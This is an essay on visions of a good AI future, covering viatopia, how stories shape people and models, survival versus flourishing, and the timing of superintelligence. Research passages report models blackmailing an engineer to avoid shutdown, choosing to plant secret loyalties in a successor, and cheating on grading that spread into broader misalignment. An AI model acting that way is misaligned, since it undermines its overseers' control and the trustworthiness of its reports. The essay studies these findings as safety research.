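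People who are sure about a moral question have good reason to want it settled rather than left open. Hardly anyone thinks a constitution should keep slavery possible in case later generations find a good argument for it. A religious believer may feel the same about their faith. Supporters of viatopia therefore have to decide which options are worth keeping, and that decision depends on some of the values they hoped to leave open. The list itself contains a similar conflict, because making a society hard to overthrow removes at least one option.

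Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious to claim that society is easy to shape now but will later become hard to change. If values can still change later, a mistake today does less harm and there is less need to keep every option open. Advanced AI makes this loss of flexibility more plausible than it was in earlier centuries, because a government with obedient AI police and soldiers might never lose power.

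Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, worries about the goal of letting better arguments win. People disagree about which arguments are better, and Dai thinks most people are poorly equipped to reflect on their values. They may also adopt moral views partly to gain status, which few will admit. Dai thinks solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, one convincing enough for everyone to accept. That may ask too much, since courts and scientific journals work fairly well without such agreement. But judges and scientists can usually check some of their conclusions against evidence, and there is no known experiment for settling moral questions such as how many happy beings there should be.

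A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggests never settling on a final answer, so that society is a viatopia "all the way down". This would keep society from committing to a future that only seems excellent. But some options disappear if nobody uses them, as when a couple keep postponing deciding whether to have children until they no longer can.

### Could regulated markets do the job?

Simon doubts that society needs a new kind of institution. Governments could prevent any company from controlling superintelligence alone, tax activities that harm other people, and otherwise let buyers and sellers decide. In Simon's view, a good future would emerge without anyone having to describe it.

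Simon at first based this on two theorems in economics, which he took to show that markets without failures maximise social welfare. Ord replied that they don't show this. The first theorem is that an ideal market reaches a point where nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Suppose ten people share 100 loaves of bread, and one has 91 while the others have one each. As long as the rich person wants all 91, nobody can gain without that person losing, so the outcome meets this condition even though nine people are hungry. The second theorem is that markets can reach a fair outcome if somebody first redistributes wealth, perhaps on a huge scale. Simon agreed that redistribution was important, but still thought that markets, taxes and existing political institutions were a good place to start.

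This is a sensible proposal for sharing wealth among people who can buy things and vote. It does much less for a chicken or a digital servant, because neither has money. A tax on harm could protect them, but only if voters had already decided that hurting them was wrong. The proposal therefore has the same problem as the common-sense utopia, whose happy citizens could overlook a serious wrong.

### Who is in charge in the meantime?

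Mathers also noticed that the viatopia essay doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This is surprising, because *Convergence and Compromise* treats concentrated power as one of the main obstacles to a good future. But MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) lists preventing it among the most promising kinds of work, and *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after AGI arrives.

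It is still unclear who would protect a viatopia. If its rules are hard to overturn, someone must be strong enough to enforce them, and that enforcer could decide to stay in charge permanently. Plan A has the same problem because it gives AI the final say over weapons. Expiring leases and temporary institutions help only if the people who hold power leave when their terms end.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter objects to the word "we" in statements about what we should aim for. The reader thinks that if people could agree on where to go, they would have done so already. Another reader asks how AI companies and the people their systems may replace would agree before anyone makes irreversible changes.

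Tristan Katz, commenting on the forum version, thinks that anyone who describes a good world after superintelligence should also say that the priority is to delay superintelligence until it is safe. He compares leaving this out to promoting nuclear power before the first bomb without warning people about the bomb. MacAskill also recommends slowing the intelligence explosion, so the two may disagree mainly about emphasis. If Kokotajlo is right that the explosion will start in 2027, the first irreversible decisions will be made mostly by today's company leaders and heads of government, who will have very little time to reflect on their values.

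## Do stories about the future change what people and AI systems do?

MacAskill thinks we lack a picture of how people should live alongside AGI. Such a picture matters in practice only if it would change what people do. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures programme at the Future of Life Institute, thinks it would. In Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, she says that people can't steer towards positive futures with technology unless they imagine them.

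People don't have to imagine a good outcome before it can happen. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 because mould got into a dish of bacteria. But other scientists then spent years turning penicillin into a drug, and they knew what they wanted it for. The weaker claim that picturing a future makes people more likely to work for it is therefore more plausible. Psychologists have tested this, with mixed results. Computer scientists have recently tested a similar claim about AI systems, which learn from what people write, and found larger effects.

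### Imagining a better society

In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked 201 Americans how willing they were to work for change in their society, for example by volunteering, giving money or talking to friends and family. Most had first written about their ideal society, and the rest went straight to the questions.

The people who had described a utopia averaged 4.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to act, compared with 4.34 for the others, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each group, then about 60% of the time the one who had described a utopia would be more willing to act. Describing a utopia also made people less satisfied with their society and less inclined to think it fair, by about half a standard deviation. It didn't make them more eager to escape into fantasy.

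Another experiment, with 197 people, suggests that the order matters. People who described an ideal society were more willing to act, whether they stopped there or went on to describe the present one. People who described the present first and the ideal second were no more willing than people who had imagined no utopia. An essay on AI may therefore be more likely to move readers to act if it starts with a hopeful future, before today's problems, instead of ending with one. I wouldn't rely on this much, because the experiments were small. The researchers calculated that they had only a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

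Minutes after the writing task, Fernando and colleagues measured what people said they would do, but they did not check whether anyone later volunteered. Their scale also measures willingness to change society, whatever the change. A nurse who imagines a world without disease may want faster AI, and an illustrator who imagines a world full of human artists may want to ban it, but both would score higher on the scale.

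### When a pleasant picture backfires

Other experiments suggest that imagining success can make people try less hard. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, asked 164 female students to imagine wearing beautiful high-heeled shoes. Half then imagined looking good and being admired by everyone. The other half questioned whether the shoes were so wonderful, and one wrote about tripping and getting a blister.

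Kappes and Oettingen measured systolic blood pressure, which tends to rise when the body prepares for effort. It fell by about 1.7 points among the students who kept up the pleasant fantasy and hardly changed among the others. The effect is very small, since the students started at about 109 and the type of fantasy explained only about 2% of the variation.

In two further experiments, students rated how excited, enthusiastic and active they felt on a five-point scale. Those who imagined winning a $200 essay prize averaged 2.18, compared with 2.75 for those who imagined things going badly. Those who imagined a perfect week averaged 2.27, compared with 3.00 for those who just imagined the week ahead. Seven days later, the students who had imagined a perfect week also reported getting less out of the week.

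That last result is the most interesting because it concerns what happened after people left the laboratory, but it is also fragile. Only 40 of the 49 students came back, six of the nine who didn't had imagined the perfect week, and the difference barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

In a fourth experiment, the researchers made some students thirsty. Fantasies reduced energy more when they were about a more pressing need, such as a drink for a thirsty student. Kappes and Oettingen think this happens because people enjoy the imagined success as if they already had it, so there seems to be nothing left to do. They also describe an earlier study of students with a crush on someone. Students who had more pleasant fantasies about that person were less likely to be in a relationship with them five months later.

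If that explanation is right, a glowing description of life after AI could please readers without helping to bring that life about. Fernando and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because it is hard to imagine an ideal society without noticing how far the real one falls short. A student who imagines a perfect week may not think about the present. The experiments also measured different things, and someone who feels relaxed can still say they would sign a petition.

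Oettingen's remedy is *mental contrasting*, which means imagining the wish and then the obstacle to it. Oettingen (2012) holds in *Future thought and behaviour change* that the wish has to come first. For example, an official might picture the United States and China checking each other's data centres, as they do in Plan A, and then remember that the monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet. Paying engineers to build it would be an obvious next step.

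However, *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) found that mental contrasting makes people's commitment depend on how likely they think they are to succeed. Someone will commit if they think the obstacle is manageable, but has little reason to if they think it is hopeless. The AI Futures Project itself doubts that Plan A will happen, so an official who took the exercise seriously might reasonably give up.

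Oettingen and colleagues found the same link when people contrasted an imagined bad future with a good present. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* suggests that a dystopia can motivate people by giving them something to avoid. So people may not need a hopeful picture of the future to start working on AI safety, as long as they think the work could succeed.

### What dark stories do

Jones and Paris (2018), in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, tested the effects of dystopian fiction in three experiments with 272 adults and more than 700 students. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, in which a cruel elite rules over poor districts until a teenager helps start a rebellion, then watched scenes from the film. All participants rated how justified various actions are against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

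| Action against an unjust government | After *The Hunger Games* | No story |
|---|---|---|
| Civil disobedience | 73 | 74 |
| Property damage | 34 | 28 |
| Violent protest | 27 | 21 |
| Armed rebellion | 27 | 20 |

Violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no political message, didn't have this effect, and neither did real news about violent protests in Thailand. Jones and Paris conclude that people were responding to the story's lesson and not just to the fighting. But some of the differences in the third experiment were small enough to be due to chance.

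Jones and Paris found no sign that dark fiction makes audiences cynical or passive, as many people worry it does. People who had seen *The Hunger Games* trusted politicians about as much as everyone else did, and were just as likely to say they would contact their representative or sign a petition.

*The Hunger Games* is about human rulers and shows a rebellion that viewers could imagine joining, whereas a viewer of *The Terminator* learns mainly that machines are dangerous. The effect of the first on viewers therefore doesn't show that the second makes people want to regulate AI. The most relevant evidence is a study of "killer robots" that Jones and Paris describe in Good Authority. Science fiction about these robots didn't affect the general public's attitudes to autonomous weapons, but it did appear to influence people who consume a lot of science fiction. If AI companies employ many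 such people, stories could influence the builders of AI more than voters.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Some critics of the AI safety movement say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw either no headlines or five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits.

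The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe, whatever they had read.

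This is good evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose between dangers that a person can rate highly at the same time. To test whether alarming headlines distract governments, researchers would need to look at budgets, hearings and laws.

Warnings of extinction may also fail to move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about extinction did worst in every demographic group. This fits the poll Jain describes, in which hardly any of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue.

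Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. The 1983 television film *The Day After* seems to be a counterexample, because it helped change opinion on nuclear weapons. They think it had this effect because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody has similar memories of an AI takeover.

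They work for organisations that want public pressure on AI companies, and they recommend talking about jobs and children partly to reduce catastrophic risk. I doubt that concern about jobs and children turns so easily into concern about catastrophe. Voters who write to their representatives about chatbots and children may get a good law on that subject, but it would do nothing to stop a superintelligent system from escaping.

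### Visions and policy proposals

Stories might affect policy without changing public opinion if they reach a few powerful people. In a Good Authority article, Jones and Paris mention research by Furman and Musgrave, who found evidence that Tom Clancy's thrillers shaped important parts of US foreign policy under Presidents Reagan and George H. W. Bush.

For AI, the evidence is about how visions and policies go together. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three manifestos:

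- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and wants an international effort to halt AI development or regulate it strictly.
- The investor Marc Andreessen expects technology to bring abundance, and treats regulation as an obstacle.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harm to marginalised groups, imagines communities shaping technology for themselves and refusing systems that hurt them.

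Each proposal makes sense if the vision behind it is right. People who expect extinction will accept slower economic growth to prevent it, while any delay looks like a loss to people who expect abundance.

But a close reading of three texts can't show that the visions caused the proposals. An investor who already dislikes regulation has a reason to favour a vision in which regulation does harm. Each group is also represented by only one organisation or person, chosen for their prominence, and none of the texts is a law. To find out whether visions affect decisions, researchers could give randomly chosen legislative staff different accounts of the future and see which amendments they draft.

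Oldenburg and Papyshev also argue that all three groups treat AI's path as more or less fixed, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. They cite a study of Chinese, American, French and German AI strategies, all of which describe AI as inevitable. The criticism is fair to the strategies, because a government that believes it can't stop a technology won't consider whether to stop it. It seems less fair to MIRI, which thinks disaster is inevitable only if people build superintelligence and spends much of its effort urging them not to.

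### How a model could learn to play the villain

A language model is in a stranger position than a human reader of *The Terminator*, who knows they are not the robot, because some of the text the model learns from is about systems like itself.

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. In *post-training*, the company uses further examples and rewards to turn it into a helpful assistant. After pretraining alone, a model given the words "You are an AI assistant" will continue the text in whatever way its training makes likely. If most of the AI systems in its training text lie to their makers when someone tries to switch them off, lying becomes a likely continuation. Post-training should correct this, but it can't cover every situation. Researchers call the result *self-fulfilling misalignment*,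 because people's fears about AI end up in the training data and make the AI behave as they feared.

Stories could also change how an AI system behaves by changing how people talk to it. Scientific American describes an MIT Media Lab study in which everyone used the same model, but users who expected the chatbot to be manipulative talked to it in ways that made it act as they expected.

### Training on good and bad examples

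Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of pretraining directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained versions of a small language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), changing only the text about AI. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two others, they added millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one version and well for the other.

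The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, which came from Agent-4's plot in *AI 2027*, the model has to design its successor and can either give it the goals the developers want or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before post-training. The invented documents covered situations like those in the familiar scenarios, but not like those in the new ones.

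| What the model read about AI | Familiar scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect that carried over to scenarios the added documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't carry over. Even the model trained on a million bad examples picked the bad action only about half the time, which is what choosing at random would produce. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good examples help, but much weaker evidence that bad ones make a model malicious. Ordinary discussion of AI did seem to do some harm, since removing it lowered the rate of bad actions by 14 to 18 percentage points.

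All four versions then had the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Even the version trained with extra examples of badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that can recognise it. However, bad examples had a lasting effect when the researchers added them late in training.

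A company could use this method fairly cheaply, without training a new model from scratch, because most of the benefit came from adding good examples in the last tenth of pretraining. The method lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning by two to four percentage points.

However, the models were tested on choosing the better of two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well for a week with access to a company's computers. The models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers could afford to train each version only once. They also didn't use the reinforcement learning that companies now use to train models for long tasks. The good examples also didn't prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

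### Anthropic's stories about good AI

Anthropic has tried something similar on its own, much larger models. In one of its tests, which uses a fictional scenario, an AI system can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a longer account of the same work, concludes that post-training had mostly failed to cover such behaviour, rather than accidentally rewarding it. Claude's safety training consisted largely of conversations, so when the model had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. It treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as if it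 had stopped playing Claude and started playing a character from science fiction.

So the researchers generated stories about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave, and trained models on them. The stories were not about blackmail, but they reduced bad behaviour in the tests. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the stories. The benefit of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

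Examples of good conduct seem to work better when the AI also explains its reasons. Across three tests of this kind, a model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on examples of an AI resisting temptation lowered the rate to 15%, and to about 3% when the AI in the examples also discussed its values and reasons. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advises a user who faces a moral dilemma, produced the same improvement. The documents that Tice and colleagues wrote also explained why the AI had rejected the bad option.

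These stories are not about a good future in the way *Machines of Loving Grace* is. A description of a world without cancer doesn't teach a model what to do when an engineer is about to shut it down. A grim story could be more useful if its AI character has a chance to seize power, thinks about it and explains why it won't. There may be good reasons to write hopeful essays about AI, but training better models is probably not one of them, and companies can generate the stories they need.

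### Where good examples may not be enough

Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. It also says that its checks can't yet rule out a model taking catastrophic action on its own, and that nobody knows whether these methods will keep working as models become more capable.

One reason for doubt is that a more capable model may identify with a different character. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports a warning from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger that the problem could become far worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AI. People have written plenty about helpful assistants, but most writing about superintelligence is frightening. Companies could add stories about a kind superintelligence, but the writers would have to guess how one would think.

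Bad behaviour can also have causes that stories can't remove. A model could learn to game its grading, as Christiano fears, even if it had never read about a dishonest machine. But what it has read may affect how much the cheating leads to other bad behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* describes an experiment in which models that learned to cheat on tasks became misaligned more broadly. When researchers first gave the models documents that presented this cheating as distinct from being bad in general, the broader misalignment disappeared.

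Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that people can keep publishing warnings about AI despite the risk of self-fulfilling misalignment. Adding good examples to the training data worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it worked with the warnings still in the data. They make an exception for text that could help a model avoid detection. For instance, a detailed account of how a company monitors its models' reasoning could teach a model to work out when somebody is watching.

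## Should a picture of success change which safety work comes first?

A clear idea of success could change what people work on, even though hopeful essays may do little to make AI models behave better. Someone who thinks survival is enough will mostly want to prevent an AI takeover, while someone who thinks most surviving worlds would waste nearly all their potential may care just as much about who controls AI and what values it has. The order of work also depends on what would happen without extra effort, how long people can safely wait, and how long each task takes.

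### Survival or flourishing?

MacAskill divides the value of the future into two parts. *Surviving* (S) is the probability that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century. *Flourishing* (F) is the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future. Multiplying them gives the expected value:

$$EV \approx S \times F$$

Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which is close to what MacAskill believes. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

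The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the two starting figures. In general, perfecting the outcome is better than perfecting survival by a factor of

$$\frac{S(1-F)}{F(1-S)},$$

which is above 1 whenever F is lower than S. So the bigger problem is whichever figure is lower.

| S | F | Gain from perfecting survival | Gain from perfecting the outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
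| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 65% | 50% | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

The figures for S and F in the top three rows come from MacAskill's essay and from Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), which sets out the model in full. The fourth row is for someone who thinks most surviving futures would be nearly as good as possible. The last row is for someone almost as pessimistic about survival as Soares.

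In this model, a future worth only 1% of the best feasible one still counts as survival, so a permanent dictatorship might too. Preventing such a dictatorship would then count as work on flourishing, even though most people would call it preventing a catastrophe.

The gain of 0.72 is also a maximum that nobody expects to reach, because a best feasible future is one so good that humanity has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing as well. Comparing small improvements is more useful for deciding what to do next. With MacAskill's figures, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.001 and one more point of flourishing adds 0.008. Work on flourishing is the better choice if the same effort would raise it by more than an eighth as many points as it would raise survival.

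Forethought adds that a world that barely escapes disaster may still not have a good future. Suppose half of possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing of 19%, and the other half are badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing of 1%. If people prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that they live in a badly run world. The expected flourishing of the world they save is therefore 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across all the possible worlds, so saving it is worth only about a fifth as much as it first seemed. Higher risk could also go with a better future. If computers can do far more than we think, AI is more dangerous, but the best futures are also better.

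### Can anyone improve the long-term future?

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is tractability, meaning how much progress people can make for a given effort. For this reason, he is confident only that flourishing and survival are "in the same ballpark" as priorities.

Forethought guesses that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as the problem of survival, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. It suggests that neglect and difficulty cancel out, which would make flourishing about 100 times as important. Forethought concludes only that flourishing is at least roughly as important as survival, which is sensible given how uncertain these guesses are.

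There are good reasons to expect slow progress. Governments would have to agree on rules for settling space or for the rights of AI systems, sometimes against the interests of their own citizens, whereas a single company can pay for alignment research and a single country can stockpile masks for a pandemic. Many of the decisions also come late in the transition, when AI systems could do most of the thinking and early human work may prove irrelevant.

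Forethought replies that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless a decade ago. Researchers made it more practical by studying small versions of the problem in the systems they had, and by founding organisations that could hire people. Similarly, someone who cares about distant stars could start by working on who may mine an asteroid. But building the field of AI safety took many years, and Forethought thinks the neglected kinds of flourishing work look better if AGI is at least three years away. If Kokotajlo is right about an intelligence explosion in 2027, most of these kinds of work will come too late.

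Someone could also reject the whole comparison because both S and F are about the long-term future. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), doubts about whether AI will cause extinction could make poverty, global health, climate change and the harms AI is already causing relatively more important. A person with those doubts might leave AI safety altogether instead of moving to space law.

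### What will happen anyway?

Amodei concentrates on risks because he thinks people's actions can greatly change them, whereas he expects market forces to deliver the technology and "many (not all)" of its benefits. A drug company will pay for an AI that finds cancer drugs, but it has much less reason to pay someone to find out whether that AI has a hidden goal. A charity with a million dollars to spend should therefore probably fund the search for hidden goals.

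But markets also reward some kinds of safety. A bank won't buy an AI agent that deletes its records, so companies will fix that fault without help from charities. The leverage argument is strongest for dangers that customers can't see or that mostly affect other people.

The words "not all" matter even more, because markets serve those who can pay, which leaves out many poor people, animals, digital beings and people who haven't been born. Markets also won't necessarily protect democracy, since companies can profit from selling to dictators. Amodei himself doesn't expect poor countries or democracy to benefit automatically, so the leverage argument is a reason to work on these benefits as well as on risks.

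Forethought thinks survival may eventually attract plenty of money, because most people don't want to die. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. On that basis, about 330 million Americans would together be willing to pay

$$330{,}000{,}000 \times \$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = \$3.3 \text{ trillion}$$

to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills them all by a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody expects governments to spend that much, but the wish to survive is there, and clearer signs of danger could turn some of it into money. There is no similar demand for a fair division of other galaxies.

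The poll Jain describes is a reason for caution about this, because most of the voters who expected extinction didn't treat AI as a priority. And if hardly anyone cares about distant galaxies, it may be very hard to raise money for work on them. Warning people about a danger to their own lives is usually easier than interesting them in something completely new.

### How long should people wait?

Safety work takes time, so people who want more of it often want to delay superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long a delay would be worth it for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette.

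The simplest version of the model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, everyone might keep the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy when

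$$(1-x) \times 1{,}400 > 40,$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

In practice, people can also delay the launch to do more safety work. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch, so waiting also lowers the average chance of survival by about two points. These effects nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the first year's wait gains five points and loses little more than one, so a much longer wait makes sense.

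The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

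The longest delays mostly occur when safety work progresses at a moderate speed, because waiting achieves little if the work is very slow, and the work is soon finished if it is very fast.

The table doesn't show how much risk remains at the launch. Working through the model's assumptions, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

$$r = \frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + k},$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $k$ measures how fast safety work reduces the risk. For a fall of 10% a year, $k$ is about 0.105 and $r$ is about 19%. Someone who followed this version of the model would wait nine years to bring the risk down from 50%, and then accept nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

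The answer also differs between people. With the same rate of safety progress, the best launch risk is 48% for a person with ten years left to live and 13% for a person with 60. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore usually shortens the best delay.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the 9.4-year delay becomes 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the delay drops to 6.7 years. If each extra year of life is also worth a little less than the one before, it rises to 8.4 years.

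The timing of a pause matters more than these adjustments. Researchers can probably learn fastest once they have a finished system to test, so a month's delay then may improve safety more than a month's delay now. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing before full deployment, typically for months or a few years. The length of the pause should also depend on what the tests find.

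### Who is missing from the calculation?

Bostrom counts only people who are alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects to leaving out future generations. Counting them could make a large difference. If the future would contain about 8 trillion people, a thousand times as many as are alive now, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 billion lives on average. At the present rate, it takes about 1,300 years for that many people to die.

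Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) also reaches a much lower limit on acceptable risk by considering humanity as a whole. It weighs the risk from superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while waiting to deploy it, and finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. So if researchers share a technique that makes AI somewhat safer, a selfish company might launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

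Some people doubt that future people should dominate the decision. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that risks to human existence have extraordinary moral weight. Some commenters on the forum version of Bostrom's paper agree, and point out that people are having fewer children and mostly vote on present concerns. Others reply that governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for hundreds of years, and that earlier generations who reasoned like Bostrom might have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

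Even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit mentions parents who want their children to be happy, and people who don't want the world to end. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He accepts that the wish to avoid the end of the world needs a separate analysis. He also says he would endorse this way of counting only as one part of ethics.

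Haggstrom's most practical objection is that most people would have no say in the launch of a superintelligence, whereas a patient chooses whether to have surgery. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. Without something like that, the surgery comparison is misleading, because a few company leaders would be deciding for eight billion people without their consent.

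A delay could also go wrong. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, such as a pause that exempts the military or a temporary ban that becomes permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out that a company's existing systems remain dangerous while it pauses.

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one participant guesses that a pause could be ten times as useful once AI can help with the problems people are pausing to solve. Another replies that there can be more than one pause, and that an early one would give governments practice. They also worry that AI will speed up coding and persuasion long before it is any good at philosophy. Work on inspections and monitoring makes sense on either view, because governments would need these to enforce a pause whenever it comes.

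### Working backwards from a good outcome

*Backcasting* means starting with a desired future and working backwards to what people would have to do to reach it, whereas forecasting starts with the present and estimates what will probably happen. The energy researcher John Robinson introduced the term "backcasting" in 1982 for a method of comparing energy futures instead of predicting the most likely one.

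For AI, a planner might start with a country in 2045 where AI does most of the work of the army, the police and the civil service, but voters can still remove the government. Forethought recommends several safeguards against AI-assisted coups that would help. With invented dates, the plan could look like this:

1. **2045.** A president loses an election and leaves office. The AI systems in the army would have refused to help the president stay.
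2. **2035.** Several companies supply those systems, so no single supplier can corrupt them all. The courts and the legislature can both inspect them.
3. **2030.** The law requires government AI to refuse requests to help with a coup. Auditors can also detect a system that is secretly loyal to one person.
4. **2028.** AI companies have security that stops even their own chief executives from secretly changing a model. Auditors have practised on models with known secret loyalties.
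5. **The next 12 months.** Researchers plant secret loyalties in small models and ask other teams to find them. Lawyers draft a clause on coups for military AI contracts. Each leading company lists everyone who can retrain its models without a second person's approval.

The tasks in the last step are specific and require few resources, and people can start them without agreeing on what an ideal society looks like. The plan also shows that preventing autocracy depends on alignment, because a system can't reliably refuse an illegal order if its developers can't control what it has learned.

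Backcasting is especially useful for finding work that has to start early. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A company could draw up its list in a week, but a new law on military AI may take years.

The method's obvious weakness is that each step may be wrong. There could be an easier route, or a coup in 2029 could make the rest of the plan useless. If an intelligence explosion starts in 2027, the law and the audits would come far too late, and the planner would have to rely on company security and contracts. The chosen outcome may also be a mistake, so it is safer to work back from something like MacAskill's viatopia, where people can still change direction, than from a detailed utopia.

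### Which work comes first?

The table is a rough judgement of how strongly each argument supports six kinds of work. "Pace" means Bostrom's argument about people alive today.

| Work | Scale | Leverage | Pace | Backcasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Medium: necessary but not sufficient | High: customers can't see hidden goals | High: it shortens the wait | High: other safeguards depend on it |
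| Preventing autocracy | High: a bad regime could last | High: dictators pay too | Medium: a badly designed pause could help a dictator | High: laws take years |
| AI character | High: it may shape many later decisions | Medium: users may prefer flattery | Medium: it could make a launch safer | High: companies are choosing now |
| Space governance | High: most resources are in space | Medium: there is little demand for fairness | Low: it saves few lives soon | Medium: small legal changes can start now |
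| Better collective decisions | High: they affect everything else | Medium: few people will pay | Medium: governments must act on safety tests | High: institutions change slowly |
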